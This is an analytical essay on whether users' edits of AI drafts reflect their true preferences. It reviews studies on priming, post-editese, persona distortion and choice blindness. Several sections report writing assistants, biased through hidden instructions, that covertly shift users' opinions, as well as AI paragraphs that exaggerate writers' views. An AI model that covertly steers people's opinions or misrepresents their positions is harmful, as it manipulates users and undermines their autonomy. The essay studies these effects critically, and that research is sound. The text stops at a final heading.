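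Omissions may be the hardest faults to catch, because there is nothing on the screen to correct. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 beginners who wrote audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what a video shows. One cooking video displayed an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, which two AI drafts, one good and one poor, left out. Of the 16 people who described the video from scratch, 14 included the instruction. Among people who edited a draft, 5 of 8 added it to the good one and only 1 of 6 to the poor one, which needed many other corrections.

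The numbers are small, but nearly everyone who worked alone thought the baking powder belonged in the description. A preference learner trained on edits to the poor draft would infer that five out of six users did not want it.

### Wording that carries over

Unlike inattention or laziness, priming predicts that the draft should influence even the sentences that users write themselves. Do and colleagues give an example from a clip of the film *Tangled*. A participant saw that the draft left out the heroine hiding, and added a line about it. The line called her "the woman", as the draft did, instead of Rapunzel. Inattention and laziness don't explain this well, because the participant noticed the omission and made the effort to fix it, but they may not have known her name.

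Translation researchers have looked for such traces on a larger scale, and call them post-editese. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared post-edited translations with ones that people had written from scratch, using three collections of texts. In all six comparisons, the post-edited translations had a 1% to 5% narrower range of words. The unedited machine translations were narrower still, so the editors had restored only some of the missing variety. In two of the three collections, however, the translators did only light post-editing, so their instructions may explain some of the shortfall. The evidence from other work is mixed. Toral cites Daems and colleagues (2017), who found that neither human readers nor a classifier using 55 features of the text could identify post-edited translations.

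The French editorials suggest that some features of a draft survive editing better than others. The idiomatic draft had a wider vocabulary than the literal one, and its sentences departed further from the English. Scourneau and De Faria Pires still found the difference in vocabulary after students edited the drafts, but no longer found a reliable difference in sentence structure. The students may have rebuilt awkward sentences while keeping most of the words. If so, the edits would give a preference learner better information about which sentence structures people like than about which words they like.

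### Reluctance that varies with the draft

Misra and colleagues' theory allows for users who edit very little, provided that they are equally reluctant to change every draft. But the students with the idiomatic translation corrected errors half as often as those with the literal one. Liu and colleagues found a similar imbalance among professional editors, who changed 68% of the segments in the leading system's translations but only 35% of those in human translations, even though raters had found more serious problems in the human ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors overlook errors in human translations because the patterns are familiar.

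Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, measured the same kind of difference with money at stake. They asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference. Some abstracts came from published papers, and GPT-4o wrote others about the same research. A computer picked one of each editor's abstracts at random, and the editor earned an extra $15 if reviewers accepted it.

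When the editors did not know who had written the abstracts, they made smaller edits to the AI-written ones. The average edit distance was 245 characters, compared with 310 for the human-written ones, and the difference estimated with a statistical model was about 63 characters. Editors also found the AI-written abstracts more readable, and the more readable they found an abstract, the less they changed it. Editors with doctorates, however, made larger edits to the AI-written abstracts than to the human-written ones.

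The reversal may have occurred because experienced researchers noticed faults that others missed in fluent prose, or because they had firmer ideas about how an abstract should read. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody wrote an abstract unaided. It also doesn't show that the lighter editing did any harm. Reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI-written abstracts and 73% of the edited human-written ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

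Knowing the source also affected editing. Editors who learned that an abstract was human-written made smaller changes, with the average falling from 310 characters to 248. For AI-written abstracts it fell from 245 to 210, which could be chance. (The paper's conclusion describes this as an increase, but its figures show a decrease.)

The same person may therefore edit one draft less than another because it reads more smoothly, or because they believe an expert wrote it. Preference training would wrongly treat this greater reluctance to edit as a preference, as it did with the formal emails that looked finished.

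### When staying close to the draft is sensible

A person can also stay near a starting point because it is informative. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, gives the example of a buyer who bases an offer for a four-bedroom house on the price of the three-bedroom house next door. Adjusting from that price is a good strategy. A corrector who keeps a doubtful label because the parser is usually right could be reasoning the same way, in which case it would be wrong to call this a bias.

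The preferences of Berzak and colleagues' judges provide a test of the objection, because correctors approved some labels that only one parser had produced and some that both had. When only one parser had produced the label, the judges preferred the human-based alternative in 74% to 85% of cases, so keeping the label was usually a mistake. When both had produced it, the judges were almost evenly divided on parts of speech and relation labels, choosing the human-based version 52% of the time for each, but they still favoured it for head words, at 58.5%. The objection therefore holds for many of the labels the parsers agreed on, but fails for most of the others.

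In Liu and colleagues' study, editors also produced better translations by staying close to a machine's draft. Post-edited translations from the leading system ranked in the top group for quality in both language pairs, above translations that professionals had written from scratch, and cost about 60% as much by the researchers' estimate.

However, an edit can produce a good final text without being a good record of what the person wanted. Just as the price of the house next door is evidence of what a house is worth, a formal draft may be evidence of what clients expect, but it is weak evidence of how formal this user likes to be. The problem is clearest for the labels on which judgements were evenly divided. The two versions were about equally acceptable, yet the correctors had approved the one on their screen. Similarly, "Kind regards" and "Best wishes" may suit a user equally well in an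 email. The user is likely to keep whichever one is in the draft, and a preference learner trained on the sent emails will treat it as the user's choice.

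## The case that users leave drafts alone because they like them

The user might also keep "Kind regards" because they think it is better than the sign-off they would have chosen. On this account, people who send a draft unchanged have read it, compared it with what they wanted to say, and found nothing worth changing. Likewise, the user who sent the email at 7.4 stopped there because they were satisfied.

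A draft can also express what a user means better than they could alone. Suppose a user is rescheduling a meeting for the second time and wants to sound sorry without sounding disorganised. Alone, they might write three clumsy sentences that achieve neither. If the draft achieves both in one sentence, it is closer to what they meant than their own email would have been.

People can also recognise preferences that they could not have stated. A user might never think to ask for an email that offers a client two alternative times, but know they want to keep the offer when they see it in the draft. They already wanted to keep the client happy, and the draft gave them a better way to do it.

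If users keep drafts because they like them, they should still choose the AI's text when they have already written their own and the choice saves no work. *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that gave people this choice. These are the experiments mentioned earlier, in which people edited far less than the researchers had expected.

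### Choosing between two finished paragraphs

The main study had 1,501 writers, who matched the UK population in age, gender and race. Each gave an opinion on three political proposals drawn at random from a pool of 100, such as mandatory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph. The writers had to edit it until they felt it reflected their opinion. Finally, they chose which version they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, or said they liked both equally.

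Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. The median similarity between the texts before and after editing was 0.96, on a scale based on edit distance where 1 means identical. Writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63.0% of 4,503 cases, and preferred their own in 15.7%. In 52.1% of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

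Convenience can't explain these choices, because both paragraphs were already finished. It can still explain why writers edited so little, since editing took effort. A writer could prefer the AI paragraph to their own, notice two sentences that weren't quite right, and leave them, so the choice doesn't show that the writer had nothing left to change.

Priming is less likely to explain the sparse editing here than in everyday use. The writers had already put their opinions into their own words, so other wordings should have come to mind more easily.

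The percentages also limit how often writers could have left an AI paragraph unedited despite disliking it. Writers left 77% of the AI paragraphs unedited and strictly preferred 63% to their own, so they did both in at least 40% of cases. They strictly preferred their own paragraph in only 15.7% of cases. Even if they left the AI paragraph unedited in all of those cases, they still liked about four in five of the unedited paragraphs at least as much as their own. A preference learner could fairly treat the lack of edits as a sign that the AI had usually done no worse than the writer, but it would have much less reason to conclude that the text was exactly what the writer wanted.

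More than half of the choices favoured the AI paragraph whichever input the AI had received, even when it had only the agreement rating and had to supply all the reasons itself. The writers may have recognised reasons they held but hadn't thought to list, as the approval account suggests. They may also have accepted any sensible argument for their side.

### How the writers came across

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes of the text and its author, without knowing that AI had written any of them. Röttger and colleagues compared the ratings of each writer's own paragraph with those of the AI paragraph, including any edits. They excluded cases where the writer had strictly preferred their own version, so the comparison covers AI text that the writers had accepted.

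The AI paragraphs changed readers' impressions on every attribute. The researchers also asked the writers to rate how acceptable they would find each kind of change, from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

| Change in readers' impression | Average size, on a 100-point scale | Writers' average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +22.7 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.0 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.3 | 71.7 |
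| More extreme political opinion | +4.3 | 35.0 |

Readers also thought the writers were more confident (+7.4), more optimistic (+9.5) and less angry (−3.2), and more often assumed they were educated and had high incomes. The writers had accepted paragraphs that changed their apparent opinions, emotions and background, even though they generally disliked the idea of AI changing any of these.

The writers' objections may be consistent with their choices, because the researchers asked about each change separately, but the writers had to accept or reject a whole paragraph. The changes they found most acceptable also tended to be the largest. Someone who cares about being clear and informative could reasonably accept sounding slightly more extreme.

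The AI paragraphs also had practical advantages. In a later study, 802 readers received 20p for each of four paragraphs and decided how much of it to give the writer. They were told that the writer would get three times that amount and could return some of it. On average, they gave 1.56p more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. In another study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with proposals before and after reading, and the AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further than the unassisted ones. Both advantages came mostly from the paragraphs that had changed readers' impressions the most. Where the changes were small, the extra amount given fell to 0.58p and the AI paragraphs were no more persuasive than the unassisted ones. A writer who wanted to win people over would therefore have had good reason to keep the more distorted text.

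Many writers said the AI paragraph better reflected their opinion, which is different from saying it would better persuade readers. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This is a more serious problem for the approval account than the differences in the table, because a defender can dismiss a writer's own paragraph as clumsy, but the writer's answers about themselves don't depend on how well they write. The defender can still reply that the writers were thinking of their arguments, which the AI may have stated better, and not of how confident or extreme they would seem.

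The AI paragraphs also made writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes. For example, the spread (standard deviation) of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5. If each paragraph had captured its writer's opinion more exactly, the differences between writers should arguably have become clearer. But writers could also seem more alike because they got paragraphs they liked, if nearly everyone wants to sound confident and the AI helps hesitant writers do so.

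### Text that sounds less like its author

Users may also be happy with a text that doesn't match their usual style. Participants in the study by Baumler and colleagues rated their edited drafts as no less representative of their style than the texts they wrote alone, even though the style model placed the drafts closer to AI writing. When asked how they would prefer to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 chose editing an AI draft, 20 chose writing alone, and 3 chose using the draft unedited.

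Baumler and colleagues offer two interpretations. The participants may have missed traces of AI style that they would have removed had they noticed them. Or the model may have picked up features of language that people don't regard as part of their style. In the second case, the participants would have been right to stop editing where they did, even though the edited texts still differed from the unaided ones. The study can't show which interpretation is right, partly because people wrote the unaided texts for different tasks than the edited texts.

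*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use an AI model however they liked. Those who had it write much of the essay found the result less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI found theirs, yet they were about as satisfied with it. They seem to have noticed the loss and accepted it, although these heavy users had chosen to rely on the AI and may have cared less about their voice to begin with.

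### Warning writers about the changes

Röttger and colleagues considered two explanations for why writers accepted changes they objected to. Writers might not realise that AI changes how they come across, or they might knowingly accept the change in return for clearer text. To test these explanations, they repeated the procedure with 669 new writers, most of whom had to acknowledge a warning before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing. One group read that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, another read that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and a third read about all four effects.

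None of the warnings reliably changed how often writers edited or which paragraph they preferred. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and strictly preferred 57.8%. It is therefore unlikely that writers accepted the text only because they had never heard that AI could exaggerate their opinions. If that were the reason, the warnings should have led some of them to tone the text down or choose their own version.

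However, writers who know about a general tendency can still miss it in a particular paragraph. The warning did not identify which sentences made them sound extreme, or whether their paragraph had the problem. An average change of about four points out of 100 may be too small to spot in a single text, especially since writers can't see what readers think of them. Some may also have dismissed the warning without absorbing it. A more demanding test would show writers how readers had judged the paragraph they were about to accept.

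### Making the AI paragraphs more faithful

If writers put up with exaggeration to get clearer text, they should welcome a paragraph that is equally clear and less exaggerated. Röttger and colleagues tried to produce such paragraphs in a third study, with 769 writers and AI paragraphs based on bullet points. Without any intervention, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did. With an added instruction to preserve the writer's position, the gap was 6.2 points, but the decrease could be due to chance.

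A method called reranking worked better. The researchers used ratings from the main study to train two models. One predicts how strongly readers will think the author of an AI paragraph agrees with the proposal, from 0 to 100. The other uses the writer's bullet points to predict the same thing for the paragraph the writer would produce alone. The AI then writes ten candidate paragraphs, and the system picks the one with the lowest penalty:

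penalty = w × | |s − 50| − |t − 50| |

Here s is the prediction for the candidate, t is the prediction for the writer's own paragraph, and 50 is neutral. The weight w is 0.688 if the candidate seems more extreme than the writer's own paragraph and 0.448 if it seems more moderate, because more writers objected to seeming extreme. Suppose the prediction for the writer's own paragraph is 70. A candidate at 78 is 8 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 5.5. A candidate at 60 is 10 points too moderate but gets a penalty of 4.5, so the system ranks it higher.

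Reranking cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers also strictly preferred the AI paragraph less often, in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

The fall suggests that many writers paid attention to the text. Writers who chose the AI paragraph out of habit, or because they assumed AI writes better, would have chosen it equally often in both conditions. However, the writers' choices moved away from the version that represented their positions more faithfully.

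Röttger and colleagues think this probably happened because reranking also removed changes that writers liked. Compared with no intervention, reranking reduced the gain in apparent confidence by 27.3%, in clarity by 26.9% and in knowledge by 16.7%. Readers tend to see people with stronger opinions as clearer and more confident, so a system that selects more moderate paragraphs will often select less clear ones too.

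As a result, the writers were never offered a choice between two equally clear paragraphs that differed only in how extreme they seemed, which would have tested the trade-off directly. The results are equally consistent with writers noticing the exaggeration and accepting it for the sake of clarity, or being drawn to clear, confident prose without noticing the exaggeration.

### Approval that survives a second look

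Asking people to explain their decisions can help separate considered approval from inattention. Someone who has already thought about a text should make the same decision when they have to give a reason. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this with 129 university students who had written short proposals for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions for revising the proposal. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed, with problems such as invented references or an irrelevant data source. Half of the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other half also had to write a short justification for each decision.

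| Suggestions accepted | Without justification | With justification |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |

If students accepted suggestions because they approved of them, having to give reasons should not have reduced acceptance. It didn't for the sound suggestions, but students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer of the flawed ones. Much of the acceptance among the other students was therefore not considered judgement. Of the students who didn't have to give reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions. That 31% took a median of 53 seconds to decide, compared with 120 seconds for the rest of their group.

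These results also weaken the conclusion that people who ignore a warning must be making an informed choice. All the students saw a note saying that AI-generated content can include mistakes, yet those who gave no reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions. Requiring students to think about each suggestion helped where the general warning had not been enough. Röttger and colleagues' writers might also have edited more if they had been required to defend each sentence.

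Even with the requirement, students accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions. They most often justified this with vague endorsements such as "it's reasonable", and some repeated the AI's claims about the benefits. They seem to have deferred to plausible prose or lacked the knowledge to see the problem. The comparison with opinion writing is imperfect because an invented reference is wrong whatever the student prefers, but a writer may want a more forceful paragraph.

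People's stated reasons are also uncertain evidence of why they chose something. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI responses and explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly presented the response they had rejected as their choice. They failed to report the switch 91% of the time, and many praised the response they had rejected. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people noticed between a third and a half of such switches when the choices concerned their own moral and political attitudes. Röttger and colleagues did not switch anything, so this result doesn't cast doubt on what their writers chose. But a writer who says the AI paragraph reflects their opinion better may have chosen it because it sounded more polished, and come up with the reason afterwards.

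Some empty edits clearly involve little thought. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes people who tested AI systems for faults and used an AI tool to draft their reports. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafts unedited, and one said that with AI they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Other people edit with care but miss a subtle error. Do and colleagues gave 15 of their beginners a draft that described a circle as surrounding the centre of a neuron, when it surrounded only the centre of one part. Only two changed the description. The other 13 missed the error, so leaving it in doesn't show that they approved of it.

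### When more depends on the text

The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study had little at stake, since nobody they knew would read their paragraphs. The researchers acknowledge that people may check and edit AI text more carefully when their job or reputation depends on it.

Yet professionals also leave many drafts nearly untouched. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes security analysts who investigated alerts with an AI assistant that drafted their closing reports. Across 108 reports, they kept a median of 96.7% of the draft. They tended either to keep almost everything or to discard most of it, with 59 reports at 95% or above and 28 below 75%. When they used part of a draft, they most often removed only the recommended action and left the analysis unchanged. The analysts seem to have approved drafts selectively, because they would not have rejected some or singled out the recommendation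 if they had never read them. But a busy analyst could also save effort by fixing only the part that someone might act on.

Money doesn't necessarily make people edit AI text heavily either. In a study by Hazra and colleagues, people editing abstracts had the chance of a bonus but still changed the AI-written ones less than the human-written ones. They didn't know the source, so they couldn't have been deferring to an AI label. Both kinds of abstract had similar acceptance rates, which suggests that the editors may have been right to leave the AI text alone.

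The kind of reward also affects how much of the AI's text people keep. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) asked people to write a short sales pitch for a camera and gave half of them an AI assistant. Some could earn a bonus for clear, informative writing, and others for being more original than their competitors. In the median final pitch, 87% of the three-word sequences came from the AI when the bonus rewarded quality, and 67% when it rewarded originality.

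Both groups had money at stake, so a lack of incentive in one group doesn't explain the difference. The difference fits the view that people leave drafts alone because they like them, since the same AI wording can be good enough for a clear pitch and too generic for an original one. It also limits what a system can learn about people's preferences from the text they keep. The researchers assigned the rewards at random, so a system that saw only the drafts and the final pitches would mistake the effect of a bonus for a difference in taste.

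## The case that drafts change what users think and want

Reading a draft may change what people want from a text, as a bonus can. On this account, the user who sent the email at 7.4 sincerely wanted a formal email by the time they sent it, but only because they had just read one. If the assistant had drafted a casual email, they might have wanted that just as sincerely.

The idea that drafts change what users want has a mild and a radical version. In the mild version, the user wanted an email with a formality of 2, and the draft replaced that preference with another. In the radical version, the user would have written a 2 out of habit and had no view on formality before the draft made them think about it. No method of interpreting edits could then recover their prior preference, because they never had one.

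### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

Economists have traditionally assumed that people can rank their options, and that the ranking stays the same however someone asks for it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews two decades of experiments that contradict this. In one of them, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people considered pairs of bets like this one:

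| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips, 11 times in 12 | 24 chips, 1 time in 12 | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 79 chips, 2 times in 12 | 5 chips, 10 times in 12 | 9 chips |

When people had to choose between a safer bet and a long shot, about half took each. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% asked more for the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

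In Slovic's explanation, people who set a price anchor on the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, while people who choose pay more attention to the odds. Slovic points out that even if we call the long shot overpriced, the choice isn't necessarily the person's true preference. Several economists tried and failed to eliminate these reversals with higher stakes and clearer instructions. The reversals disappeared only in experimental markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

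Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering a question rather than recalling them, so the way the question is asked helps form the preference it is supposed to measure. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory had earlier compared designers of surveys about values to architects, who build something, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

Writing from scratch and editing a draft are also two ways to find out what someone wants from an email. If the two methods give different results, such as 2 and 7.4, the user may have constructed a different preference each time. But the results could also differ because the user was in a hurry, so researchers still need to find out what people think after they finish writing.

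The theory also applies to some kinds of writing better than others. Slovic has in mind choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgical treatments. Someone writing their first eulogy may have little idea what they want until they see some options, but someone who often writes to clients to reschedule meetings probably has a settled way of doing it.

### An assistant with an opinion

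In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment on whether a writing assistant changes what people think as well as what they write. They asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences in reply to an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other group that it is bad. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

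Another 500 people judged what opinion each sentence of the finished posts expressed. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Compared with them, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

The participants then answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had written alone, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the other direction. Each assistant moved the survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations and the opinions in the posts by about 0.5. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that the assistants changed what people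 wrote more than what they thought.

Jakesch and colleagues checked whether people had accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants moved the average post by 0.29. The shift was 0.38 among people who spent less than 160 seconds writing, so haste probably contributed. But it was still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time for five sentences. Writers also produced 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The time comparison is limited because people chose how long to spend, and those who took longer may have cared more about the topic to begin with.

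Few writers noticed the assistant's bias or its influence on them. Only 10% of those it agreed with said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. About a third of those it agreed with thought it had influenced their argument, compared with only about a fifth of those it disagreed with. When asked what the study was about, only 14% of writers mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. This low awareness makes it less likely that people changed their survey answers to please the researchers.

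The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had believed before the task, because stating an opinion earlier might have made people stick to it. The assistants had shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. The comparison between groups doesn't depend on these memories, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. But if a preference learner waits until users have edited a draft to ask what they originally wanted, their answers may already reflect the draft.

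### More topics, and opinions measured in advance

Jakesch and colleagues tested one topic and had no reliable record of what each person thought beforehand. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people were unaware of its bias or influence.

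In the first experiment that Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the pro-testing position than people who wrote alone. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing but received no suggestions. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

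Around 30% of those who received suggestions did not accept a single word, and their attitudes shifted too. These people were not a random group, so comparing them with everyone who wrote alone could mislead. But in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing would have started further from the assistant's position than the average writer, and the comparison would understate their shift.

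The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who used it moved towards its position, while people who wrote alone did not. Comparing people's opinions before and after the task gives better evidence that individuals changed than comparing groups only afterwards.

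The researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they started writing, and told others about it straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in their opinions. Warnings had also failed to make Röttger and colleagues' writers edit more, but those warnings concerned how writers come across to readers, whereas here people learned that the assistant was biased on the issue they were writing about. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the research, wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each biased suggestion to work.

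### How suggestions might change minds

The simplest explanation, that the suggestions contained good arguments, seems incomplete. Someone who had never considered that standardized tests might help poorer students could reasonably think better of testing after reading the point. But *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' work, concludes that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. The weaker effect of the list supports this, although people may have read the list less carefully than text that kept appearing at their cursor. Jakesch and colleagues add that people's writing should have changed gradually if they were persuaded as arguments accumulated, but their participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence.

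People may also persuade themselves by writing. Williams-Ceci described to Dolan three ways this could happen. People may adjust their attitude to match what they wrote, because a mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer what they think from what they wrote, much as they would infer someone else's opinion. Or the points they just wrote about may come to mind most easily when the survey asks for their view. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

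Self-persuasion fits the finding that co-writing has more effect than reading. People who accepted no suggestions wrote every word themselves, but they could still have persuaded themselves by putting the assistant's ideas in their own words.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found signs that writers do this. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, playing back a recording of each session, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. Several interviewees said that suggestions had interrupted them while they were still working out what to say. They stopped searching their memory and started judging whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort. One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake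 news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". On this view, suggestions change opinions partly by displacing the thoughts people would otherwise have had.

The logs also support this view. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. Their posts tended to cover the same topics as the suggestions. Addiction and distraction, for example, accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' posts. The odds that a post mentioned a topic were about four times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. When Bhat and colleagues counted only text that people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

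Those odds probably overstate the influence, because the assistant continues whatever a person has already typed. Someone who starts a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. The comparison between groups avoids this problem and shows that the critical assistant's users wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

The interviews also show how little an edit can reveal about the thoughts a draft displaced. One writer accepted a sentence saying that overall, social media is good for society, then deleted "overall" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. A preference learner could learn from this edit that the writer wanted a more cautious claim, but not what they would have written about without the suggestion. Another writer agreed with the critical assistant that social media is harmful, but said they would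 probably have given a different reason from the one in their post.

Even suggestions that people reject can determine what they write about. Two of the writers disliked the favourable assistant's claims so much that they wrote counterarguments, which expressed their own opinions but on subjects that came from its suggestions.

### Losing track of one's own choice

If people infer what they want from what they appear to have chosen, their memory of those choices matters. Wu's experiment suggests that this memory is often poor. People chose between AI responses, and Wu switched four of each person's choices. People explained choices they had not made, and 39 of the 50 did not report any of the switches. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched choice "choice blindness".

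Some people may have noticed more than they reported. By Wu's count, 40% showed some awareness of the switches, and nine people who had not objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations also fitted the person's original choice better than the response on the screen. People can therefore keep some memory of a choice without using it to correct the record, and a company that collects only the recorded choices would still end up with the switched response.

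The experiment shows that people are poor at monitoring their choices between unfamiliar texts, but not that drafts change what people want, because someone can fail to notice a switch without coming to prefer the substitute. The participants were comparing answers to other people's questions, had no use for either answer and edited nothing. They also couldn't see the two responses side by side when they gave their reasons. Someone who has spent ten minutes reworking an email to a client has more to remember and more reason to care.

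Earlier experiments that Wu cites come closer to showing preference change. When researchers made people believe they had chosen a face they had rejected, that belief influenced their later choices. Secretly reversing people's answers to political questions also shifted how they intended to vote. Similarly, a user who sees "Kind regards" in all their sent emails could conclude that they like signing off that way, even though the assistant put it there. This is a guess, because no one in these experiments was writing.

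### How long the change lasts

Neither Jakesch and colleagues nor Williams-Ceci and colleagues checked whether the new opinions lasted beyond the session. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary, and evidence on other kinds of constructed preference suggests they may be right.

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to imagine choosing between two jobs. One had a better salary and more vacation, while the other had a short commute and a private office. The students rated features like these before they saw the offers, when they chose, and a week later. When they chose, they rated the good features of their chosen job as more desirable than before and its bad features as less undesirable. They had exaggerated their earlier preferences rather than reversing them, which made a close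 decision easier. A week later, their desirability ratings had returned to their original levels.

In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices, and the researchers collected the ratings again within about 15 minutes. By then, three of the four groups of choosers had returned to their original ratings. The exception was the group that had picked the better-paid job.

The change may not have disappeared completely. In the first experiment, the students also rated how much each feature mattered, from 0 to 8. The average rating for the features on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.57 when they chose, and was only 4.75 a week later. With so few students, the remaining difference could be due to chance.

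Simon and colleagues expect changes to last longer when the options are new to people or when people keep returning to the same decision. Users of writing assistants often face the same decisions again, since they write the same kinds of email every week. But nobody was trying to influence the students in these experiments, who came up with their own reasons for a choice they already leaned toward. A shift caused by an outside suggestion may fade faster or more slowly than theirs.

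Even a short-lived change would affect what a preference learner records, because users edit while the draft is still fresh. Suppose reading the email at 8 makes the user want something near 7.4 for 15 minutes, after which they go back to wanting a 2. The log stores the 7.4. If the assistant drafts another formal email the following week, the user may briefly want a 7.4 again. Their edits would then look like those of someone who consistently prefers formal emails, although they prefer them only while using the assistant.

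### From opinions to preferences about writing

The experiments with biased assistants measured opinions about social media, testing and crime. None measured how people would like to write in future, so applying the results to a preference for formal emails is an extrapolation.

That step is easiest when a preference about writing rests on a belief. A user may want to be formal because they think clients expect it, and they can be wrong about that, just as people can be wrong about the effects of standardized tests. A formal draft could change the belief, especially if the user regards the assistant as an expert. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, only 15% of the writers whose views the assistant contradicted said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

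The step is harder to make when the preference is a matter of taste or habit. A lifelong dislike of the word "enquire", for example, isn't an opinion that an argument could change. Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study moved AI drafts towards the style they used when writing alone, which would be surprising if they had no preferences about style until they read the draft. The radical version of the account is therefore unlikely to be true of style in general. It could still be true of features that people rarely think about, such as whether to put the reason for a request before or after it in an email. Experiments lasting a few minutes can't show whether long use of an assistant permanently changes people's style.

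The experiments also used assistants that deliberately pushed one position. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to see how large the effect could be, and chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. Bhat and colleagues caution that the persuasive effects may depend on the assistant being opinionated. An ordinary assistant doesn't try to convince anyone that emails should be formal. But it may have a consistent style, and a user who sees hundreds of its drafts gets far more exposure than a participant in a single experiment.

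Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* contrasts questions such as the death penalty with a banal email, where the AI's influence may not matter much. That is probably right for the person sending the email, but the influence matters more for a system learning users' preferences, because the same small shift would recur in every email it learns from.

### Being persuaded by good reasons

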